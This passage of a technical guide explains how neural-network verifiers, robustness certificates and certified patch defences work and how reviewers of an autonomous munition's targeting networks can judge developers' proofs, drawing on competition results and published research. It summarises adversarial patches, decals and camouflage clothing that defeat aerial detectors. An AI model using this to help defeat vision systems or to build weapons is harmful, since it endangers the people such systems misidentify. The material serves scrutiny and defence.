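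The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and a single unit, max(0, c − a − b), outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the others. The network has one such unit for each condition and adds their outputs, so the total is zero exactly when the inputs satisfy every condition. More units rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly check whether the total can reach zero, which would solve any puzzle of this kind, a problem known as 3-SAT.

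The other half of the proof is easier. Once someone guesses which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. A counterexample is therefore short and easy to check, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. The same 2017 paper introduced Reluplex, an early verifier that extended a standard method for linear problems to ReLU units, and tested it on networks that have been the field's standard benchmark ever since.

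### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The benchmark based on it has 45 small networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Their five inputs are the distance and angles between two aircraft and the speed of each. Their five outputs are scores for the possible advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

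Engineers who worked on the system wrote the original properties, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recount. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. For every input in that set, the network must not answer "clear of conflict", so at least one of the four turns has to score lower:

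min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict

A developer would want to prove a similar property of the example munition's steering network. When a handful of physical inputs stay within ranges an engineer can write down, the network must always, or must never, issue a particular command.

Verifiers once took anywhere from seconds to days on these networks, and some cases never finished. Today's leading tools settle all 186 standard cases, often in a couple of seconds each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They prove 139 and find counterexamples to the other 47. The properties therefore fail in about a quarter of the cases, so it is worth running a verifier even when everyone expects a proof.

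### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. For the 2026 edition, which finished in Lisbon in July, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The organisers ran the tools themselves, on rented machines of similar cost. Each case has a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits for a whole benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, with no bonus for speed. "Unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

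The field has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools under the same scoring. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and tunes the slopes of the relaxation to tighten the bounds. In 2026 Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second and the French tool PyRAT third.

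α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent. That figure flatters the state of the art, since almost a third of the cases involve tiny networks with 30 inputs. The benchmarks closest to a weapon's networks give a more mixed picture. This table shows α,β-CROWN's results on them:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
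| ACAS Xu | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO, simplified object detector | 8,112 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 |

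The image benchmarks mostly test whether a network's answer stays the same under any small change to some or all of an image's pixels. Even the proofs in those rows therefore cover only particular images and others very close to them. The percentages for CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers are also not shares of ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, first removed the images that a simple method could already verify. For the transformers, it also removed the images for which it could find a counterexample.

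The last row needs the most care. Four tools "solved" the whole Collins Aerospace benchmark, but they did so by finding violations of the property in all six cases. A developer could truthfully tell a reviewer that current verifiers handle a network with 1.2 million inputs with a 100 per cent success rate, and the reviewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the property had been proved.

The time limits are short because the organisers pay for the machines. A developer with a few months could let a verifier run for days on each case, which might settle some that the competition left unsettled. Longer runs help. α,β-CROWN needed about 18 minutes for each of the last three VGG16 cases and finished the other fifteen in under half a minute. But when the work doubles with every split, ten times as much computing may allow only three or four more splits.

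### Why the parameter count misleads

A network's parameter count can be a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, but 77 of their 200 cases remained unresolved.

The first thing that matters more is how much of the network the permitted inputs can affect. In some of the VGG16 cases only one pixel can change, so most units stay on or stay off for every permitted input, and the verifier can represent them exactly. If every pixel can change, far more units could be either on or off.

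The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. An always-on unit passes its input z along unchanged, but a network can also compute z as ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1. If z ranges from 0.5 to 2, this version gives the verifier two undecided units instead of one it can treat exactly. Relusplitter, a 2026 benchmark, uses this idea to make old problems harder without changing what the networks compute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of its cases, but the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, failed to settle 12.

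The type of layer also matters. Transformers multiply internal quantities by one another, and linear bounds on a product are loose when those quantities can vary widely, so the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

How a network is trained also makes a large difference to whether a verifier can finish. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image networks with methods that make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000, and those timeouts alone would take one machine about 35 days. When the verifier checked small changes to the pixels, it timed out on 6.6 per cent of images for one network and 14.3 per cent for a wider version of it. It timed out on only about 1.3 per cent for two networks trained to withstand changes four times as large, but those networks label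 only about 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84 or 85 per cent for the first two.

That trade-off would matter to a reviewer of the example munition. Changes that make the recognition network easier to verify can also make it confuse more vehicles. The proofs in the file would look better, but more of the 99 vehicles the munition should leave alone might be at risk.

### Detectors and multimodal models

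The simplified YOLO network is the closest thing in the competition to a battlefield detector, but the two are not very similar. Its proposers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network and used images 52 pixels square. Detectors in everyday use commonly take images 640 pixels square, which gives them about 150 times as many inputs.

Its specification is also weaker than a weapons lawyer would want. A case counts as proved if, for every small change to the picture, at least one output box still finds the right object. This rules out missing a tank, but the network could also label an empty patch of road as a tank and still meet the specification. For the example munition, that false detection is the dangerous error, and a developer would have to write a separate specification for it.

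The traffic-sign results are a warning about shrinking networks to save power, which is tempting for developers of small munitions. The traffic-sign networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of the 45 cases.

Multimodal models, which take in both text and images, are much further from being verifiable. Intelligence staff can use them to sift reports and suggest targets, and the large ones have many billions of parameters. Even a model with one billion would have about 13,000 times as many as the larger of the two competition transformers. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as VGG16 shows, but these models also consist largely of the layers that are hardest to verify. Someone would also have to define mathematically which answers are unacceptable, even when the output is a paragraph about a suspected command post.

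Verifiers can handle a small network attached to a large one. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 intermediate units sorts those lists into two classes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases, 662 of them with counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model. A targeting staff could use this kind of filter to block certain requests, and a developer could prove properties of the filter, but those proofs wouldn't apply to the model behind it.

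### How far to believe "proved"

Verifiers, like other programs, can have bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools drew at least one penalty, for a wrong answer or for a counterexample that was missing or failed the organisers' check. The totals ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, a tool from Munich, to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a newcomer. Agate's author blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

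Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on that input. A false proof is harder to catch, because running the network a few times will not reveal it. In the competition, when tools disagree, the organisers side with the tool reporting a violation only if it supplies an input that breaks the property, so a false proof earns 10 points if no tool finds such an input.

SobolBox, a one-person project from India, samples the network's inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds satisfy it. Its author acknowledges that these answers are unsound. It still scored full marks on two benchmarks, and the organisers credited it with 204 proofs overall and penalised it twice.

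The scoring also allows some guessing. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so reporting "proved" raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 15 in 16, or about 94 per cent. That rule is sensible for a contest among researchers, but it should not be carried over to a certificate about which vehicles a weapon attacks.

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, had suspiciously good results on the vision-transformer benchmark. It reported proofs for all 200 cases at around a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received no penalty, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues note that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. On another benchmark, which uses distorted handwritten digits, eight cases had counterexamples. ACT found one and was penalized on the other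 seven. Its transformer results may be a real advance, but they are still unconfirmed.

Some benchmarks test for this directly. For SAT ReLU, a researcher at Manchester builds networks from 100 logic puzzles whose answers he already knows. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods struggle to find, which makes it more likely to expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed SoundnessBench, found 45 counterexamples in the 60 cases and received its only main-track penalty there. Vibecheck found 39 and received no penalty. PyRAT found only seven, but it also avoided a penalty because it left the hard cases unanswered, which a reviewer should prefer to guessing.

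Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also a co-author of the competition report, produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding system. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make largely by instructing an AI. It settled 3,108 cases in the main track without a penalty, a cleaner record than most of the tools that researchers have refined over years. This is good evidence about those cases but weaker evidence about the next network, especially if no human has read all the code. A weapons developer will be able to use the same technique to produce a private verifier that has never entered any competition.

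Running two verifiers is an easy way to guard against errors, provided they are independent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both give wrong results.

### The specification file

A sound verifier can still prove the wrong property if the specification is wrong. In VNN-LIB, the competition's standard specification language, the developer describes a counterexample rather than the property itself. To prove that the example munition turns inwards near the edge, the developer describes a state in which it is near the edge and does not turn inwards, and the verifier tries to show that no such state exists.

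Suppose a typing error swaps two limits, so that the distance to the edge must be more than 50 metres and less than 20. No state fits that description, so a verifier will correctly report the property as proved for any network. The developer can catch this error by confirming that an ordinary flight state lies inside the described set, and by running the verifier on a property known to be false to see whether it finds the counterexample.

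A lawyer is unlikely to spot such an error by reading the file. In one example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a one-line property of a digit-recognition network takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. They also complained that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the usual file format for the networks, had a formally defined meaning. The ONNX manual describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence, with little more detail than that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Two tools could therefore interpret the same file differently. VNN-LIB has since improved, because version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and standard programs for reading it.

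### Proof checkers

The more thorough remedy is to check the verifier's work instead of trusting it. The verifier outputs its proof step by step, and a separate, much simpler program called a proof checker confirms each step.

For the toy steering network the whole argument fits in three lines:

max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The checker has to confirm that the first two lines are valid for x between −1 and 1, and then add them. The check does not depend on how the verifier found them, or on whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. If the verifier split the problem, the checker also confirms that the parts cover the whole input set. A program that does only this can be short enough for an expert to read in full.

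There may be no short proof that a counterexample does not exist, so the written proof can grow with every branch the verifier explored. Omri Isac and colleagues described how a neural-network verifier could produce such proofs in 2022, and other groups have followed, but the competition still does not require them. Ladner and colleagues call that requirement a longer-term goal.

For a steering network of a few hundred units, a reviewer could probably get a checked proof today. For the recognition network, the developer may be able to offer only the verifier's own answer. The reviewer should then ask which tool and version produced it, whether an independent tool agrees, and how many cases ended in "unknown". The weapon is most likely to go wrong in those unknown cases, and a developer who lists only the proofs leaves them out.

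## Reading a robustness certificate against camouflage, weather and stickers

Most of the proofs a developer can offer for the recognition network will be robustness certificates. Each one proves that the network gives the same answer for a particular picture and every picture within a stated distance of it. Weather, time of day and paint applied by an enemy all change what the munition's camera records, so a reviewer has to know whether those changes fall within that distance.

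### What a radius allows

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most certificates measure the distance between a picture x₀ and an altered version x in one of two ways. The maximum-change norm is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|

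‖x − x₀‖₂ = √(Σ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)²)

A norm ball is the set of all pictures within some distance ε, the radius, of x₀. A network is locally robust at x₀ if its highest-scoring label is the same throughout the ball:

If ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x₀).

Definitions of robustness vary. Cordeiro and colleagues define it as a limit on how much a network's outputs can change. A network can meet that definition and still change its label if the two top scores are close, so a reviewer should check which definition the developer's proof uses.

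Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A maximum-change radius of 2/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to two steps, independently of the others, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 118 to 122. For a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, this radius allows up to 5³⁰⁷² storable pictures, a number with 2,148 digits. A proof covers all of these pictures, which would look the same to a person.

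### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and that also have a robustness certificate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for the networks that Kaulen trained to be easier to verify. Four of the six are below. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 200 kinds.

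| Test pictures | Radius | Correct when unaltered | Certified accuracy | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

In the first row, the network labels 17.5 per cent of the pictures correctly but without a certificate. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 percentage points of that. For the remaining 11 per cent or so, the verifier found a nearly identical picture that the network labels differently.

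The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, but it may not be less robust. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached 74.6 per cent and the narrower one 72.6. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

Kaulen used a form of certified training, which reduces errors on example pictures but also calculates interval bounds around each example and penalises the network when the bounds allow another label. His method combines this penalty with a milder one, based on the worst altered pictures that a quick search can find. The training makes the network less sensitive to small changes, which tightens the bounds, but the network also loses some of the detail that distinguishes similar objects. For the network trained at 8/255, nearly two-thirds of the test pictures have either a wrong label or no certificate.

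A robustness certificate can hold even when the network's answer is wrong, so a verifier may well prove that a bus labelled "tracked armoured vehicle" keeps that label throughout the ball. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because it counts only images whose predicted label matches a checked test label, but the images a munition takes in flight have no checked labels.

A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that the developer has proofs for 66 per cent of the photographs in one collection. The figure is at best an estimate for new photographs, and a good one only if the collection resembles what the camera will record.

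A developer could give a lawyer more useful evidence by proving a different property. Ordinary certified accuracy penalises mistaking a bus for a lorry as much as mistaking it for a tank. For the 99 vehicles that the munition should leave alone, the developer could instead prove that no picture in the ball scores above the firing threshold for "tracked armoured vehicle". This claim addresses the error that gets people killed, and it should be easier to prove because it is weaker.

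### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers often run out of time on large image networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. For each image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose that a noisy copy of x₀ gets the label "bus" with probability p, and that p is more than one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the winning label then stays the same for every picture within a Euclidean radius of

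R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share p of the curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof works because altering the picture by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most copies keep their label. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight towards pictures with another label, and the probability of "bus" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R.

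Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Researchers commonly use 100,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is only 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

The confidence level also means that each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being false, so a reviewer should allow for about ten false certificates in a test of 10,000 pictures. Certificates from a sound verifier don't have this chance of error.

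The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a munition that runs the network once per picture to save time. Adding noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Zhou, Wei and colleagues point out in *MRCert* (2026) that smoothing seriously reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures from large collections such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object.

### How far real changes move a picture

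A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. If brighter sunlight raises every number by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new pictures is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A sticker that covers 1 per cent of the picture changes about 1,500 numbers. If it turns black pixels white, each of those numbers changes by 1, and the distance is √1,500, also about 39. On a grey surface, the same sticker would produce about half that distance.

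| Change to a 224 by 224 picture | Largest change to one number | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every number rises by one step | 1/255 | 1.5 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255/255 | 1.7 |
| Every number changes by two steps | 2/255 | 3.0 |
| Every number rises by a tenth of the range | 25.5/255 | 39 |
| A 1 per cent sticker turns black to white | 255/255 | 39 |

The smoothing radius of 1.16 covers none of these changes, not even one pixel turning from black to white. The 2/255 ball covers only the first and third rows. To reach a radius of 39 with 100,000 unanimous copies, a developer would need noise with a standard deviation σ of about 10, ten times the difference between black and white. No network could recognise anything through that noise.

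Haze has a similar effect. Suppose it replaces a fifth of each number in the picture with a uniform grey, and the scene typically differs from that grey by 0.4. Then each number changes by about 0.08, and the distance between the hazy picture and the clear one is about 31.

A reviewer should not accept a small-radius certificate as evidence about weather. A change that takes an image outside the certified ball won't necessarily fool the network, and most good networks cope with a slightly brighter picture, but the developer has not proved that this one does. Input sets defined by a few physical quantities, such as the sun's angle and the density of haze, suit weather much better.

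### Stickers and camouflage as weapons

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised, usually by computer, to make a network give the wrong answer. A small patch can be enough. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) tested digital patches covering 3 per cent of each picture against ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and 95.5 per cent of those from CIFAR-10.

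Xiang and colleagues give two reasons why a small patch can change ResNet-50's output. Each local feature draws on a region 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture, so the patch can influence features everywhere. The network then averages the features, and the patch can produce values large enough to dominate the average.

Patches can hide a target or make a network classify a bus as a tank, and the second error matters most to a reviewer. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which patches pushed a network towards whichever label the attacker chose, so an enemy who wanted to provoke an atrocity could try to get a bus classified as a tank.

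Most of the published work on aerial images concerns hiding objects from detectors. In 2020 Den Hollander and colleagues tested patches against detectors that search drone footage for large military assets, such as aircraft. They found that a patch covering only a small part of an object could prevent its detection, and considered such patches a realistic alternative to camouflage nets. Du and colleagues later put printed patches on and around real cars, photographed them from above, and reported that the detector performed much worse.

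Patterns that work on a screen may fail once printed and left in the sun. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) addresses this problem and cites both of these studies. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) covers decals seen from almost directly overhead and limits their designs to colours that inks can produce. The evidence that patches can hide vehicles is therefore fairly good, but a success rate measured with one camera, height and season is little guide to the rate under other conditions.

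*VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for designing clothing that hides its wearer from drones' detectors without looking odd to a human observer, and reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors. If a surrendering crew wear such clothing, the munition may not detect them. In that case, a rule against firing while a person is visible beside the vehicle will not protect them.

### How a patch defence earns a certificate

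A norm ball is a poor model of a sticker, because a sticker can change a few pixel values by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Certified patch defences instead use the set of all images that someone could make by placing any pattern inside one region of limited size, anywhere in the image.

PatchGuard, the 2020 defence, uses a network whose features each draw on only a small region, such as 17 by 17 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. The defence looks for a cluster of abnormally strong features and removes it before adding up the rest. An attacker can produce strong features, which the defence removes, or weak ones, which cannot change the total enough to matter. Using such small regions makes the network less accurate.

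Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, keep the ordinary network and cover parts of the picture instead. They choose a set of masks, normally 36, such that at least one completely hides any patch of the permitted size. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network once with each mask in place. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each minority answer in turn, keep its mask, and add every mask in the set as a second one. If the answer never changes, return it.
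3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

A labelled test picture gets a certificate if the network classifies it correctly under every possible pair of masks, which takes 666 runs to check. If an enemy adds a patch to a certified picture, one of the first masks hides it completely, so the network receives only clean pixels and gives the right answer whichever second mask is added. Step 1 cannot return a wrong answer, because at least one of the 36 answers is right. Step 2 cannot return one either, because some second mask will hide the patch and restore the right answer, which breaks the agreement. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes step 2, so the procedure never reaches step 3.

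The table gives results on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture.

| Defence | Correct when unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, 2021 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, 2025 (its developers' figures) | 84.5% | 75.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs some caution. It uses a single round of smaller masks, arranged so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the labels for the masked pictures disagree, the defence returns one that appears exactly six times. But an attacker influences every picture in which the patch is still visible. He could try to make one of them give the right label, so that it appears seven times, and six others give the same wrong label, which the defence would then return. The paper's four theorems concern whether the masks cover the patch, not whether the vote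 returns the right label. Until someone checks the voting step independently, a reviewer should treat the 75.5 per cent figure as an unproven claim.

CertMask may also be slow. A 2 per cent patch requires well over a thousand masks by the paper's formula, and the network has to run once for each.

### When the patch breaks the assumptions

These defences assume a maximum patch size, and usually one square patch. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls as the assumptions become more realistic. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 68.2 per cent for one square patch covering 1 per cent of the picture, 49.8 per cent when the patch could be any rectangle of that area, and 45.8 per cent for two 1 per cent squares. For a square of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, it was 20.5 per cent.

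A sticker on a vehicle also grows in the picture as the munition approaches. If it covers 1 per cent of the picture at 400 metres, it reaches 2 per cent at about 283 metres, and a certificate for patches up to 2 per cent no longer applies for the last 5.7 seconds of flight. If the software crops each picture around the vehicle, the sticker's share of the crop stays roughly constant, but it may be above 2 per cent from the start. A full camouflage paint scheme is far outside any of these assumptions.

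Small targets cause another difficulty. PatchCleanser's masks for a 2 per cent patch are 64 pixels square, so one mask can completely hide a vehicle smaller than that, and the network can then get the answer right only from the surroundings. A certificate for such a picture would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the network recognises churned mud or a parade ground instead of the vehicle.

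In its standard setting, PatchCleanser needed 672 milliseconds per picture, during which the example munition would fly 34 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3 per cent. A small munition's processor would probably be slower than the researchers' machine.

Results may not carry over to other kinds of image either. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of German traffic-sign images with two ordinary networks. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unpatched images by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively.

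Yet before that extra training, the defended networks labelled about 73 and 75 per cent of pictures correctly under real digital patches. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and actual accuracy can be far higher. The size of the gap is unclear here because the attacker designed those patches against the undefended networks, and patches designed against the defence could do more damage.

The example munition also has to find vehicles in a wide scene, which is harder than labelling an already framed picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which extends masking to object detectors and certifies that they will still find particular objects despite a patch. It improved certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier defences. But it certifies only against patches that hide objects, so its proof would not rule out a patch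 on a bus that makes the detector report a tank.

### Certifying a picture in flight

PatchCleanser's certificates require a correct label, so a developer can issue them only for test pictures. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual pictures in deployment. A weapon would be more useful to a reviewer if it could check each new picture and hold fire when the check failed.

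Even without needing a label, the standard check can fail to certify an attacked picture. Suppose a patch has changed the network's answer from "bus" to "tank". One mask hides the patch and restores "bus", so the answers disagree and the check issues no certificate. Zhou and colleagues prove that this always happens when a patch succeeds against a picture that would otherwise have qualified. Their defence, MRCert, looks for a mask that makes the answer stable under any two further masks, and issues a certificate if the answer is also stable under any three.

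One defence has a reported certified accuracy of 35.1 per cent on ImageNet pictures attacked with patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about half a per cent of a 224-pixel picture. The guarantee assumes that the picture carries at most one such patch. It guarantees only that the patch won't change the network's label, so a network that mistakes a bus for a tank without the patch could be certified to make the same mistake with it.

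For the example munition, raising an alarm may be better than recovering the right label, because the munition can hold fire. Certified detection guarantees either the right label or an alarm. An attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which would make the defence useless in a driverless car with nobody to take over, but a munition that keeps declining to attack mainly wastes money. Detection is also easier to certify. On ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch, an older detection method called Minority Reports certified 74.3 per cent of images, but only by giving up some ordinary accuracy. At PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy, it certified about 60 per cent.

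Most detection methods can certify only pictures that the network labels correctly under every mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) extends certification to some of the pictures that the network mislabels, which is where a weapon most needs an alarm.

### Questions for the developer

A reviewer can find out a good deal about a certificate without following the mathematics:

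- Which camera took the test pictures, and from what heights and in which seasons?
- What is the certified accuracy for each type of vehicle? An overall figure of 66 per cent could combine 90 per cent for tanks with 30 per cent for buses.
- Does the proof rule out every change of label, or only a change to "tracked armoured vehicle"?
- How many centimetres wide is the largest sticker that the proof covers, at each distance from which the weapon may attack?
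- How many stickers does it allow, and of what shapes?
- If the certificate depends on noise or masks, does the fielded munition run the same procedure on every picture, and how far does it fly in the meantime?
- What does the munition do when a picture has no certificate?

If the developer cannot convert a radius into centimetres of paint or hours of daylight, the reviewer cannot use it to set conditions on the weapon's use. The certificate may still be correct and may help engineers compare two versions of the network.

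## Describing targets to a verifier with simulators and camera models

A robustness certificate starts from an existing image. A reviewer would learn more from a proof about images not yet taken, such as every view of a tank that the munition's camera could record under the approved conditions. For that proof, the developer has to define that set of images for the verifier.

### Why "every tank" is hard to write

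The property looks simple:

For every x in T, label(x) = "tracked armoured vehicle"

Here T is the set of all pictures that show a tracked armoured vehicle. A verifier needs T described by bounds or formulas on pixel values, and nobody has such a description. This is the perception specification problem, and faster verifiers do not solve it.

Much simpler scenes raise the same difficulty. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from pictures of only 128 pixels. To specify its inputs directly, they would have had to define every arrangement of those pixels that looks like a runway. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak write that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of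 real pictures a system might meet.

Many developers fall back on norm balls around individual photographs, and even that can fail. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 385 photographs to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robotic car. They wanted to prove that a slight change to a photograph moves the estimated centre only slightly. One verifier returned "unknown" and three others stopped with errors. A fifth tool produced bounds, but when each pixel could change by a thousandth of its scale, the bounds allowed the estimated centre to lie anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107 in a picture 112 pixels wide. Bukhari and colleagues warn that even successful proofs of this kind give no real guarantee for unseen data.

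The usual way round the problem is to describe the scene instead of the picture. Let s be a list of numbers, such as the vehicle's distance, its heading and the height of the sun, and let g(s) be the picture the camera would record. The property becomes:

For every s in S, label(g(s)) = "tracked armoured vehicle"

The set of scenes S is easy to write down, because each number that describes a scene has a minimum and a maximum. It also suits lawyers, who state conditions of use in terms of daylight and height rather than pixels. The hard part is now g, which must produce the correct image for every scene.

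### A camera written as formulas

For a few scenes, g can be derived from geometry. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) verified a network that lands an aircraft using camera images of the runway. They modelled the runway as two straight lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart, and the camera as an ideal pinhole that produces 16-by-16 images in which every pixel is either black or white.

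The camera model switches on a pixel if a runway line crosses one of the pixel's four edges. Testing for a crossing takes only sums, multiplication by constants and absolute values. ReLU units can compute all of these, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Perspective also requires dividing by distance, which ReLU units cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided the division by describing the aircraft's position through the points where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. Their camera model is a network with weights they calculated by hand, and it uses 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 in all.

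They joined this camera to the steering network, so the verifier had a single network that maps position to command. Then they divided the space of positions into 4,096 regions. For each region, the verifier had to show that the command stays close enough to the command at the region's centre for a separate calculation to rule out an unsafe state. This took 76 seconds per region on average. At that rate the whole grid would take about three and a half days, but this is an extrapolation, because Santa Cruz and Shoukry report timings only for 100 random regions and for the first 500.

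The proof covers every position in a region at once, but the modelled world contains only two lines. It has no shadows or tyre marks, and the camera has no noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry list among the limitations.

An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018), does something similar for LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. It divides a robot's floor plan into regions where the laser readings follow a linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of lasers and of obstacle corners, and the method needs the position of every obstacle in advance. A developer could list the obstacles in a warehouse, but not the vehicles and wreckage in a search area. A tank also has far more visible surfaces than a runway, some of which hide others, and its crew may cover it with branches.

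### A network that draws the pictures

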